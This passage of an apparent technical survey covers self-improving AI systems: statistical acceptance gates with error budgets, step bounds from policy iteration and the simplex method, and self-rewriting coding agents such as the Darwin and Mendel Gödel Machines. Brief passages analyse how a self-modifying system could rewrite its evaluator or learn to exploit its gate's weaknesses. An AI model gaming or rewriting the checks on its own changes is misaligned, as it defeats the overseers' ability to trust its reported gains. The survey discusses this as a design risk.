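In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe that practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical estimates. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes several of these systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine (covered in a later section) and AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

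A test can accept a useless change by luck, and the risk grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, a loop that tests 100 useless changes has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) control this risk with an error budget. The designer fixes a total error probability, such as 5%, and gives each test a share of it. As long as the shares add up to no more than 5%, the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is also at most 5%, even if the loop runs forever. Wu and colleagues prove this by adding up the tests' error probabilities.

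The loop must finalize the new version and set the test's share of the budget before it collects fresh results for the comparison. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares. The program must not be able to rewrite the evaluator or the record of the remaining budget. Schmidhuber's machine has no such protected part, since it can replace even its proof searcher.

The guarantee covers only the score the designer chose, and it does not ensure that the loop will find any improvements. Unlike the Gödel machine's target theorem, it also does not compare making a change now with waiting for a better one.

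A more lenient gate might accept any version that is not noticeably worse than the last. If it tolerates a loss of 0.01 each time, 40 accepted updates could reduce the score by 0.4. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical prediction software, in which Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose the gate runs the old and new versions on the same randomly chosen tasks and subtracts the old score from the new. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that if the new version is no better, the probability that n independent comparisons show an average gain of at least g is at most e^(−ng²/2).

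To keep this probability below a share α of the error budget, the gate needs

n = 2 × ln(1/α) / g²

comparisons. One way to divide a total error of 5% among infinitely many tests is to give the kth test 5% × 6/(π²k²), because the numbers 6/(π²k²) add up to 1. The first test then gets about 3% and the hundredth about 0.0003%.

| Observed gain | Comparisons at test 1 | At test 100 | At test 1,000,000 |
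|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17,500 | 63,500 | 156,000 |
| 0.01 | 69,900 | 254,000 | 622,000 |
| 0.001 | 7.0 million | 25.4 million | 62.2 million |

The number of earlier tests has only a small effect on how many comparisons the gate needs, because the share of the error budget appears inside a logarithm. The millionth test needs about nine times as many comparisons as the first. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the comparisons needed and cutting it to a tenth multiplies them by 100.

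Suppose a loop gains 0.02 at its first step and half as much at each later step. Even if every proposal succeeds, the tenth step alone needs about 10.6 billion comparisons, compared with about 40,500 if the gains had stayed at 0.02. The total gain would stay below 0.04 after any number of steps.

Under the limit from the first section, the loop can accept at most M/d steps, where d is the minimum gain. Halving d doubles that limit and quadruples the comparisons needed to test each step. The total number of comparisons can therefore rise about eightfold, even though the maximum score stays the same.

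The figures in the table are for an *observed* gain. If the true gain is 0.02, the observed gain will fall below that about half the time, and the gate will then reject the change. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 90% chance of accepting it requires about 57,000 comparisons at the first test and 129,000 at the hundredth.

Other tests can need far fewer comparisons when the two versions usually give the same result. Suppose that in 500 tasks the new version succeeds 15 times where the old one fails, and fails 5 times where the old one succeeds. The observed gain is again 0.02. If neither version were better, a split at least this favorable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time, so the change would pass the first test with 500 comparisons rather than 17,500. If the gain were half as large and the results differed just as often, this kind of test would also need roughly four times as many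 comparisons.

If the designer knows in advance that there will be 100 tests, dividing the 5% equally among them also takes fewer comparisons. At an observed gain of 0.02, the 100 tests need about 3.8 million comparisons in total, instead of 5.4 million with the decreasing shares.

### Experiments with the error budget

The following results come from the revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper. In one experiment, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves, and the loop could change how finely the program divided each curve. The score was the percentage of estimates within a set margin of error. One gate accepted any change that improved the score on eight randomly chosen tasks. Another gate also required the change to pass a larger test, and these larger tests shared a 5% error budget.

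| Gate | Runs with a non-improving change | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Eight tasks, then a test at 5% each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Eight tasks, then a test within the 5% total budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Each row covers 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. The error budget did no better here than the simpler rule of allowing a 5% error each time. With a stricter margin of error, none of the three gates made a mistake and all reached the same score, so the additional testing was wasted.

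In artificial tasks with random gains and losses, 0.15% to 0.2% of runs with the error budget accepted a change that wasn't an improvement, compared with 3.4% to 4% under the simpler rule of allowing a 5% error in each test. But nearly all the mistakes the error budget prevented involved changes that made no difference. When the larger improvements were worth 0.1, runs with the error budget also accepted fewer useful changes, averaging 0.32 per run compared with 1.30 under the simpler rule.

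Tests of a fixed size become less likely to detect an improvement as the loop uses up its error budget. With at most 512 observations and a true gain of 0.1, the test in this experiment had a 29% chance of accepting the change at an error level of 5%. By the tenth test within the budget, that chance had fallen to 4.6%. Wu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would have had only a 14.6% chance, so the loop needed more data to detect the gain reliably.

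They also tried the method on an image classifier. The loop first proposed a version trained further with smaller adjustments, and tested it on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The new version was right and the old one wrong on 3,941 images, while the reverse was true on 954, so the gate accepted the change. A second proposal had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but in its own test of 25,000 images the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it.

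Most of the time went into finding the improvement. Training the classifier and its proposed successors took about four hours on one graphics processor, while comparing the versions in the two tests took about a minute. Testing could take much longer for a system that does long tasks. If each task takes ten minutes, running each version 17,500 times takes a total of 243 days of machine time.

The revision also reclassifies earlier learning runs as exploratory. One of them had adopted changes at rounds 6 and 21. Wu and colleagues recalculated the evidence for the round 21 change under several assumptions about the test and could not rule out that its true gain was zero or negative.

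### When tests stay the same size

A loop that never increases the size of its tests may eventually stop accepting changes. Each new test gets a smaller share of the error budget and so requires more evidence, but a fixed number of observations can provide only a limited amount. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the expected number of changes such a loop accepts is finite, even if it keeps finding real improvements. The loop's gate then fails Scrivens's condition that the probabilities of accepting safe changes must add up to infinity.

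Wu and colleagues show that if each test uses at most 512 observations, each either +1 or −1, the expected number of accepted changes is at most 2⁵¹² times the error budget. With a budget of 5%, that is about 7×10¹⁵², which they note is far too large to predict when a real loop would stop. A designer can avoid the limit by allowing later tests to use more data. If the gains stay the same size, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the amount of data needs to grow only slowly.

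## How many improving steps a finite search can take

We can often calculate how many steps a loop needs when it chooses among a fixed set of programs and its gate always ranks them correctly. The simplest such loop is the blind search from the first section, which draws programs at random from the whole set and keeps each new best. With 2²⁰ programs (about a million), it adopts only about 14 on average, counting the first it draws, but needs about a million proposals to find the best.

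The first number is again a sum of the form 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, because blind search adopts the jth best program only if it draws that program before any of the j − 1 better ones, which has probability 1/j.

Most of the search is spent on the last few improvements. Finding the best program takes a million proposals on average. Of these, on average 90% come after the search has adopted one of the top ten programs, and half come while it holds the second best. Finding a program in the top 1% takes 100 proposals on average, so someone who only needs a very good program can stop after a tiny fraction of the work.

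### Programs that propose other programs

In Wang's model, unlike in blind search, a better program leads to better proposals, because a program's score is the expected number of proposals it still needs to reach the best program. This definition is circular, since that number depends on which proposals the gate accepts, which in turn depends on the scores. Wang avoids the circularity by scoring the programs one at a time, starting from the best.

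In the four-program example, p₁ is the best and gets the score 0. At first the gate accepts only p₁. Since p₂ proposes p₁ with probability 3/4, it needs 4/3 proposals on average, while p₃ needs 4 and p₄ never proposes p₁. Because p₂ needs the fewest, it gets the score 4/3, and the gate then accepts it too. This reduces the average number of proposals p₃ needs from 4 to 8/3. It also lets p₄ reach p₁ through p₂, which p₄ proposes with probability 0.58, so p₄ needs about 3.06 proposals on average in total. Its score is therefore close to that of p₃, even though it can never propose p₁ itself.

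Wang proves that this method always scores the programs in order of closeness to the best one, starting with the closest. For the simulations that showed logarithmic growth, Wang used ten random systems of each size. The starting program proposed all programs with equal probability, and every other program could propose between 10 and 100 others. A straight line fitted to the expected number of proposals against the logarithm of the number of programs has an R² of 0.983. Wang also ran the loop 100 times on one system with 2²⁰ programs, and every run found the best program.

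A likely reason for the logarithm is that these random systems are tightly connected. On average, about 55 programs can propose the best one, about 3,000 can propose one of those 55, and about 166,000 can propose one of those 3,000. One more link reaches nearly all of the million programs. Making the set 55 times larger therefore adds only about one link to the route.

However, the gate needs precomputed distances to follow the shortest route. Calculating them for 2²⁰ programs means processing about 58 million possible proposals, far more than the number of programs. Wang suggests scoring programs on a sample design task instead, but leaves open what happens if the scores are noisy, biased or inconsistent.

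A score that takes less compute could leave the loop stuck. Suppose the gate ranked the same programs by their performance on a task unrelated to what they propose. If a program in the top 1% can propose 55 others, there is a 58% chance (0.99⁵⁵) that none of them is better, and the loop would then never accept another step.

### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, has a reliable gate and cannot get stuck below the best solution. It works on Markov decision processes, in which a system is in one of finitely many states. In each state the decision-maker chooses an action, which earns a reward and leads to another state, possibly at random. A policy specifies one action for each state. The value of a policy from a given state is its expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that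 arrives after ten steps counts as about 0.35.

Suppose a trader can work in town A or town B. Staying in A earns 1 a month, staying in B earns 2, and moving earns nothing that month. The initial policy is to stay in A and to move from B to A. With γ = 0.9, this policy is worth 10 from A and 9 from B.

Policy iteration checks whether taking a different action now and then following the old policy would be worth more. Moving from A to B would be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the policy for A stays the same. Staying in B would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, so the policy for B changes. B is now worth 20, so moving there from A is worth 18 instead of 8.1, and the second round changes the policy for A too. No further change helps, so the policy is optimal.

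*Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration* (Fearnley, 2010) gives the usual proof that policy iteration stops. Each round raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy can occur twice, and there are only finitely many policies. The final policy is optimal because a policy that no single switch improves is always the best one.

With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so this proof gives the same useless bound as the finite set of 100-bit programs in the first section. Mansour and Singh's *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) improves the bound to a constant times 2ⁿ/n for n states, if each round changes the action in every state where a change would be an improvement. For 100 states, that is still about 10²⁸ rounds. Mansour and Singh had no reason to think their bound was the best possible, and in practice policy iteration usually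 finishes within a few rounds.

### Improvements that count in binary

Policy iteration needs an exponential number of improvements on some problems. Friedmann constructed the first such examples for a closely related method that solves two-player games, in *A Super-Polynomial Lower Bound for the Parity Game Strategy Improvement Algorithm* (2009). Fearnley adapted these examples to Markov decision processes, which have only one decision-maker.

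In Fearnley's example, each policy represents a binary number, and policy iteration passes through every number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Each digit has a state with an action that sets the digit to 1. This action has a tiny probability of leading to a very valuable state, and otherwise leads back to the digit's state. A policy that always chose the action would eventually reach the valuable state, and the delay would not reduce the policy's value because the example does not discount later rewards.

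But policy iteration evaluates an action as if the decision-maker would take it once and then return to the old policy. By that measure, the special action adds less than 1 to the value. In each round, a chain of other states, which Friedmann calls a deceleration lane, provides a new action that adds at least 1, so policy iteration switches to that instead. The lane delays higher digits for longer, so the lower ones reach 1 first. When a higher digit changes to 1, the lane resets and the lower digits return to 0.

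Every round improves the policy, but choosing the most attractive action in each state makes the process slow. Zhong and Ye (2026) show in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that this slowdown can occur even when actions have no random effects and each state has at most two actions. In such problems, Dantzig's rule needs only a polynomial number of steps. It switches the action only in the state where the gain looks largest, then evaluates the policy again. The same proof shows that both rules terminate, but their worst-case step counts differ exponentially.

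The exponential growth starts slowly. Zhong and Ye need 118d + 9 states to build a counter with d binary digits. A problem with 1,000 states has room for only eight digits, or 256 numbers. Counting to about a million takes 2,369 states. A 100-digit counter takes 11,809 states and would never finish in practice.

### How discounting shortens the process

If the discount factor γ is fixed, policy iteration has a much better bound. Each round produces a policy worth at least as much as taking the best action once and then following the old policy. Delaying the old policy by one step multiplies its shortfall from the best possible value by γ. Each round therefore reduces the largest shortfall in any state to at most γ times its previous size.

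After k rounds, the gap is at most γᵏ times its initial size. Reducing it a million-fold takes at most ln(1,000,000)/ln(1/γ) rounds, rounded up.

| Discount factor | Rounds to halve the gap | Rounds to reduce it a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 13,809 |

These upper limits hold for Markov decision processes with any number of states. They limit how long it takes to get close to the best policy, but finding it exactly can take longer. *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, 2013) also proves a bound on finding the best policy exactly. With two actions in each of 100 states and γ = 0.9, policy iteration takes at most 24 rounds to permanently rule out at least one inferior action. There are at most 100 inferior actions, so it finds the best policy in at most 2,400 rounds.

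Earlier proofs gave much higher bounds for the same algorithm. Yinyu Ye proved the first bound of this kind in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011), and for this example it comes to 1,151,300 rounds. The bound in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* by Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) comes to 14,070. A very large upper bound may therefore reflect the limits of a proof more than the speed of the process.

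All three bounds grow as γ approaches 1, so they don't contradict the exponential examples. In Zhong and Ye's example with 2,369 states, 1/(1 − γ) has more than 1,400 digits. Hansen and colleagues conclude that policy iteration is polynomial for any fixed discount factor, but exponential without discounting or when the discount factor can vary with the problem. Heavy discounting makes the bounds small because it makes distant rewards nearly irrelevant. The guarantee would be much weaker for a system that gave substantial weight to results a million steps away.

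### Improvement that barely closes the gap

Improving a strategy in a game against an opponent can be slow even under Dantzig's rule. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (Qiao and Yao, 2026) studies games in which one player improves a strategy and the other always finds the best reply. In one game with 126 states and at most two actions in each, Dantzig's rule makes exactly 2,097,130 switches from a certain starting strategy. If γ is close enough to 1, halving the total gap between the current values and the best ones takes more than a million of these switches.

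The opponent's replies cause the delay. At certain points the opponent can send play back to the start, which cancels most of what the player gained from the last switch. If the opponent can only let play continue, the same rule needs just 20 switches.

Another rule chooses the switch with the largest total gain after the opponent has replied. Qiao and Yao construct a second family of games in which this rule also takes exponentially many steps, even if the player can alternate freely between it and Dantzig's rule. A problem can be easy to solve even when the improvement process is slow. For example, a direct method solves the 126-state game in time proportional to its size by working backwards through its parts.

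### The simplex method

The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, is another process that improves at every step and is exponential in the worst case. It solves linear programs, in which the aim is to maximize a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The possible solutions form a shape with flat sides, and some corner of that shape is the best solution if a best one exists. The method moves along edges from corner to corner, and each move, called a pivot step, increases the sum. There are finitely many corners, so it must stop. (When several constraints meet at one corner in an unusual way, a step can leave the sum unchanged, and the method needs an extra rule to avoid going in circles.)

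In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method can take exponentially many steps. The feasible region is a slightly distorted cube. The first coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and each later one lies between εx and 1 − εx, where x is the coordinate before it. The goal is to maximize the last coordinate.

With three coordinates and ε = 1/4, the eight corners have heights of 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. An edge connects each corner to the next one up, so a path can visit all eight in seven steps, each of which gains height. Another edge leads directly from the lowest corner to the highest. With 100 coordinates, the long path has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 steps and the short path still has one. The first step of the long path gains about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰, so a limit on the number of steps based on the smallest gain is useless here.

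Such examples exist for almost every major rule for choosing the next edge. Yet Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that in practice the number of pivot steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and constraints. The simplex method remains one of the most popular ways to solve linear programs, even though other methods have a polynomial worst-case bound.

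### Smoothed analysis

Spielman and Teng (2001) offered an explanation in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst possible problem, and then a small random change is made to every number in it. Speed is measured by the expected running time after that change. In a survey with the same title, they explain that if we plot running time against all possible inputs, the noise averages each peak with its surroundings. A bad case that depends on a very precise arrangement of numbers therefore has little effect.

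They proved that a version of the simplex method is polynomial by this measure. Their running-time bound grows as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, where d is the number of variables, n is the number of constraints and σ is the size of the noise. Bach and Huiberts proved a smaller bound of σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) pivot steps for a different version, and showed that the number of steps can't depend much less on σ in any version.

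The following figures are for 100 variables, 200 constraints and σ = 0.0001, leaving out constant factors:

| Basis for the estimate | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|
| Every possible corner | 9 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Spielman and Teng's bound | 10⁴²⁸ |
| Bach and Huiberts's bound | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Growth in proportion to size, as in practice | a few hundred |

For a problem of this size, the first polynomial bound was far larger than the number of corners. It still mattered because it showed that small changes to the problem tend to eliminate the bad cases. Later proofs lowered the bound.

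### Whether noise explains the speed

In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) doubt that random noise is the right explanation. Fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients in most practical linear programs are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. If the noise affects only the nonzero coefficients, the Klee–Minty example can still take exponentially many steps under Bland's rule, which always chooses the first available improvement on a fixed list.

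Real coefficients also tend to be precise. In one standard test problem, randomly changing the coefficients of a single constraint by 0.1% made the original solution miss that constraint's limit by 150% on average. Smoothed analysis gives better guarantees when there is more noise, but software manuals tell users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

Bach and colleagues instead looked at how four widely used solvers work. These solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by about one millionth, and before starting they make random changes of a similar size to the limits or the objective. Bach and colleagues prove that a simplex method with these features takes a polynomial number of steps on average if the problem is suitably scaled. Their model simplifies real solvers by assuming exact arithmetic and a particular rule for choosing edges.

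The proof resembles that of the M/d bound in the first section. It tracks four measures of progress, each of which can change only by a limited total amount. Because the solver makes random changes, most steps change at least one measure by some minimum amount. The Klee–Minty example has no such minimum.

Policy iteration can remain slow even when a problem's rewards and probabilities are changed at random. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022) constructs problems without discounting on which the algorithm takes more than polynomially many rounds after any such change below a certain size, so these bad cases do not depend on exact values.

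### Conditions a self-modifying system could meet

A minimum gain is the easiest condition to impose on a self-modifying system, because the gate can reject any improvement below it. The M/d limit then applies, but the gate may reject many small improvements that would have added up. A designer can reduce this loss by testing changes in groups, so that the gate treats ten changes worth 0.002 each as one change worth 0.02.

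The maximum score matters as much as the minimum gain. In Fearnley's example, many switches gain about 1, but values can reach (10n + 4) × 2ⁿ, so dividing the maximum value by the gain still allows an exponential number of steps. A minimum gain is therefore useful only if the designer also knows that the total possible gain is not too many times larger.

Alternatively, the gate could require each step to close at least a fixed share of the remaining gap. Suppose a program fails 1,000 tests, and the gate accepts a new version only if it fixes at least 5% of the remaining failures without adding others. The first step must fix at least 50, but once fewer than 20 failures remain, fixing one is enough. The loop can accept at most 88 steps, compared with 1,000 if each step needed to fix only one failure. This rule allows smaller gains near the end, when large ones may no longer be possible.

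However, a gate that rejects steps falling short of this requirement cannot ensure that a sufficient improvement is available. Policy iteration has that assurance because it can list every action in every state and calculate the exact effect of each switch, and only an optimal policy has no improving switch. The simplex method has a similar advantage, since a corner with no better neighbor is the best corner. Programs in general have no such property, so the loop with 1,000 failing tests could stop after three steps with 800 failures left.

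A self-modifying system could also lose a guarantee that it had at the start. Policy iteration keeps the same algorithm, states, actions, rewards and discount factor throughout. If a system can rewrite its goals or search method, each rewrite may change the numbers in the bound. A designer can prevent this by keeping those parts fixed, but the system then has less freedom to improve its method of self-improvement.

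A self-modifying system partly determines whether its own inputs are adversarial. Ordinary tasks are unlikely to resemble a binary counter by chance, and Friedmann reports that strategy improvement usually performs very well on random games and practical examples. But the system generates its own proposals and may learn which ones its gate accepts. Its proposals could then exploit the gate's weaknesses much as an adversary's would. The designer can add randomness to the choice of proposals or tests, as simplex solvers add it to their constraints, but would need a separate proof that this leads to fast progress.

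## When the gains run out, in theory and in current systems

A self-improvement loop has stopped when it can accept no further change. A loop can also keep accepting changes that gain almost nothing. The two cases may look alike to a user, but they call for different bounds, because a limit on the number of accepted changes does not limit the total gain, or vice versa.

### Approaching a ceiling

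Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of a set of tasks, and each accepted step closes 10% of the gap between its score and a ceiling of 80%. The first step adds 3 points, raising the score to 53%. After k steps the gap is 30 × 0.9ᵏ points, so the score keeps rising but never reaches 80%. The first seven steps bring more than half of the possible gain. The agent comes within one point of the ceiling after 33 steps, and the 33rd step adds only about 0.1 points.

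A real gate would end the improvement much sooner. A gate that requires a gain of at least one point accepts 11 steps and leaves the score at 70.6%. A gate with the Statistical Gödel Machine's error budget would need about 20 million comparisons to confirm the 33rd gain.

Such a ceiling can exist even if the agent could solve every task. Suppose each step repairs 8% of the tasks the agent fails and breaks 2% of those it solves. At a score of 50%, the agent gains 4 points and loses 1. At 80%, it gains and loses 1.6 points, so the score stops rising. These rates produce exactly the sequence of scores above. In general, if each step repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes, the score approaches r/(r + b), and each step closes a share r + b of the remaining gap to that limit. Halving the breakage rate to 1% would raise the ceiling to about 89%.

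The ceiling is hard to estimate from early scores. An agent that closes 10% of the gap to 80% at each step goes from 50% to 53% in its first step, and so does an agent that closes 6% of the gap to 100%. After five steps they score 62.3% and 63.3%, a difference too small for a test with a few hundred tasks to detect reliably. After 33 steps they score 79.1% and 93.5%.

Gains per step can also keep growing until they suddenly run out. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a list of L components, each right or wrong, and assume that each task needs k of them to be right. If d components are wrong, the agent solves a random task with probability ((L − d)/L)ᵏ. With 20 components and tasks that need four, repairing one of ten wrong components raises the success rate from 6.3% to 9.2%, while repairing the last one raises it from 81.5% to 100%. The last wrong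 component may take far longer to find than the first, so progress per month could slow down even as progress per accepted step grows.

### Fixed and growing sets of changes

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and tests around the model. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask when an agent that keeps revising its own work stops improving. Their proposed "stationarity dichotomy" is that the agent's gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed, and can continue only if that set keeps growing.

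The proof uses the same reasoning as the M/d limit. If quality cannot exceed 1, the total gain cannot exceed 1 minus the starting quality, so the expected gain per round must approach zero.

This limits the total gain but not the speed or the number of rounds. A jump of 0.3 could come after a thousand rounds with almost no gain.

The formal result assumes a maximum quality, which a fixed set of edits does not guarantee. For example, Lu's system that keeps adding answers to a table makes only one kind of edit but can improve forever. On a benchmark with a maximum of 100%, gains must shrink even if the set of edits keeps growing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is the assumption of a fixed maximum, which an open-ended goal would not have.

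They apply the dichotomy to agents with a frozen model, one whose trained weights W never change. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach, and that no scaffold the model can build raises quality above some ceiling V*(W). The agent must then level off at or below V*(W), but it need not slow down steadily on the way. For example, an agent might write a script that tests code in isolation, which would let it check patches it couldn't check before.

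Neither assumption is proved, and nobody can measure the set of reachable changes directly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that would keep the model fixed, add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure both the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve given many attempts.

Adding more agents does not remove the ceiling. A system that picks the best answer from several agents can get only as far as the best of them could alone, though it gets there sooner. A majority vote can do better, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, there were 23 tasks on which most of the agents failed, including at least one on which they all failed.

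One of their results does limit the number of rounds. Imagine a system that consults the same pool of agents again and again, keeps all their answers, and combines them in a weighted vote. It concentrates on the tasks that earlier rounds got wrong. Let ε₀ be the smallest share of tasks that any weighted vote of this pool would get wrong, and suppose each agent it consults beats chance by at least γ on the tasks as currently weighted. If ε₀ is above zero, this can continue for at most

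ln(1/ε₀) / (2γ²)

rounds. With ε₀ = 5% and γ = 0.1, the limit is 149 rounds. Current coding agents overwrite each draft instead of keeping and weighing all of them, so the limit does not apply to them, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues know of nobody who has built a system to which it would.

They also tested how quickly revision levels off. A coding agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero, though the unsolved issues were also becoming fewer and harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell from one saved revision to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools, so the decline is not evidence that a fixed set of changes caused it.

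### When a rising score stops meaning anything

A system that changes how it learns can raise its score without learning anything useful. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when such a system can still generalize from examples. They use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a family of predictors is learnable if a learner with enough random examples will get close to the best predictor in the family with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from.

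How many training examples a learner needs depends on the capacity of its family of predictors, which is the largest number of data points to which those predictors can assign every possible combination of labels. In one example, a learner labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree d have a capacity of d + 1. With degree 99, the learner can match any labels on 100 different numbers, including random ones, so a perfect score on those numbers is no evidence of learning. If the learner may raise the degree whenever this improves its current score, every increase can look like progress, and without a cap the capacity can grow forever.

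Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability exactly when the set of all predictors the system could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has bounded capacity. Checking each version separately is not enough. A version with a single fixed predictor has a capacity of zero, but a system that uses data to choose among a billion such versions is choosing from a set whose capacity could be as high as 29.

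The proposed two-gate safeguard accepts a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by at least a margin τ and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data. With high probability, each accepted change reduces the true error rate. The gap between the final predictor's error and that of the best permitted predictor is roughly proportional to the square root of capacity divided by the number of examples, so halving the gap at a fixed capacity takes about four times as many examples.

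This guarantee concerns the final level. If the validation data stay the same, the M/d limit also applies, so a margin of 0.02 allows at most 50 accepted steps. Wang and colleagues leave computing time out of their analysis, so they give no limit on it. They also assume that examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, and they mostly analyze changes to one part of the learner at a time. A system without a capacity cap may still learn well from the data it receives, but it has no guarantee that holds for every distribution.

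### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that used a language model to improve code, including its own. It worked only on algorithmic puzzles, as Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. Later systems rewrite whole coding agents that can handle ordinary software tasks.

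*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents. At each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children. A separate model usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes that change in a copy of its own code. The system adds the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

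The Self-Improving Coding Agent, built by Robeyns and colleagues, always uses the best version so far to write the next one. Accuracy, speed and cost determine which version is best, and working 30 seconds faster per task counts as much as scoring 5 points higher.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the performance of their line of descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as clade-level metaproductivity. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while agent B solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 28 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but B's line has solved 33 of 50 tasks and A's only 16, so the system usually picks B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel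 machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the measure from tests.

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine uses the same method of choosing parents but gives the editing agent more evidence, letting it compare one agent's attempts at two tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues also reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the same model and budget. The results below include SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages.

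| System and benchmark | Model | New versions | Time or cost | Starting score | Best or selected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | about 2 weeks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 15 | about $7,000 | 17% | 53% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 93 hours | 68.3% | 73.3% |
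| Mendel Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 96 hours | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 44 hours | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 24 | 40 hours | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The hours for the Qwen model are for runs on eight H100 graphics processors. All the models were frozen, and every run ended when it reached a preset budget, not because the system had run out of improvements.

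The scores come from different subsets of SWE-bench, so small differences between rows mean little. On the 60 tasks that Liu and colleagues used, the Mendel Gödel Machine solved three more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's creators reported 56.7% on a 60-task subset with a different model.

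The model also matters a lot. The starting agent scored higher with the 2026 Qwen model than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did with a 2024 model after 80 rewrites.

### Had the curves flattened?

The Self-Improving Coding Agent's best score rose to 22% at iteration 3, 38% at iteration 4, 47% at iteration 9 and 53% at iteration 14. In between, its score twice fell to 27%, and the last version scored 51%. Each score comes from 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. The 47% and 53% scores differ by only three tasks. The average from iteration 9 onwards is 45%, so the agent may have reached a plateau there or still been improving slowly.

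The system's gains on reasoning problems were small from the start. Robeyns and colleagues tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The starting agent averaged 76%, but its o3-mini model could score 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond by itself. The agent often passed the question to that model. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids the system added interrupted the model's reasoning.

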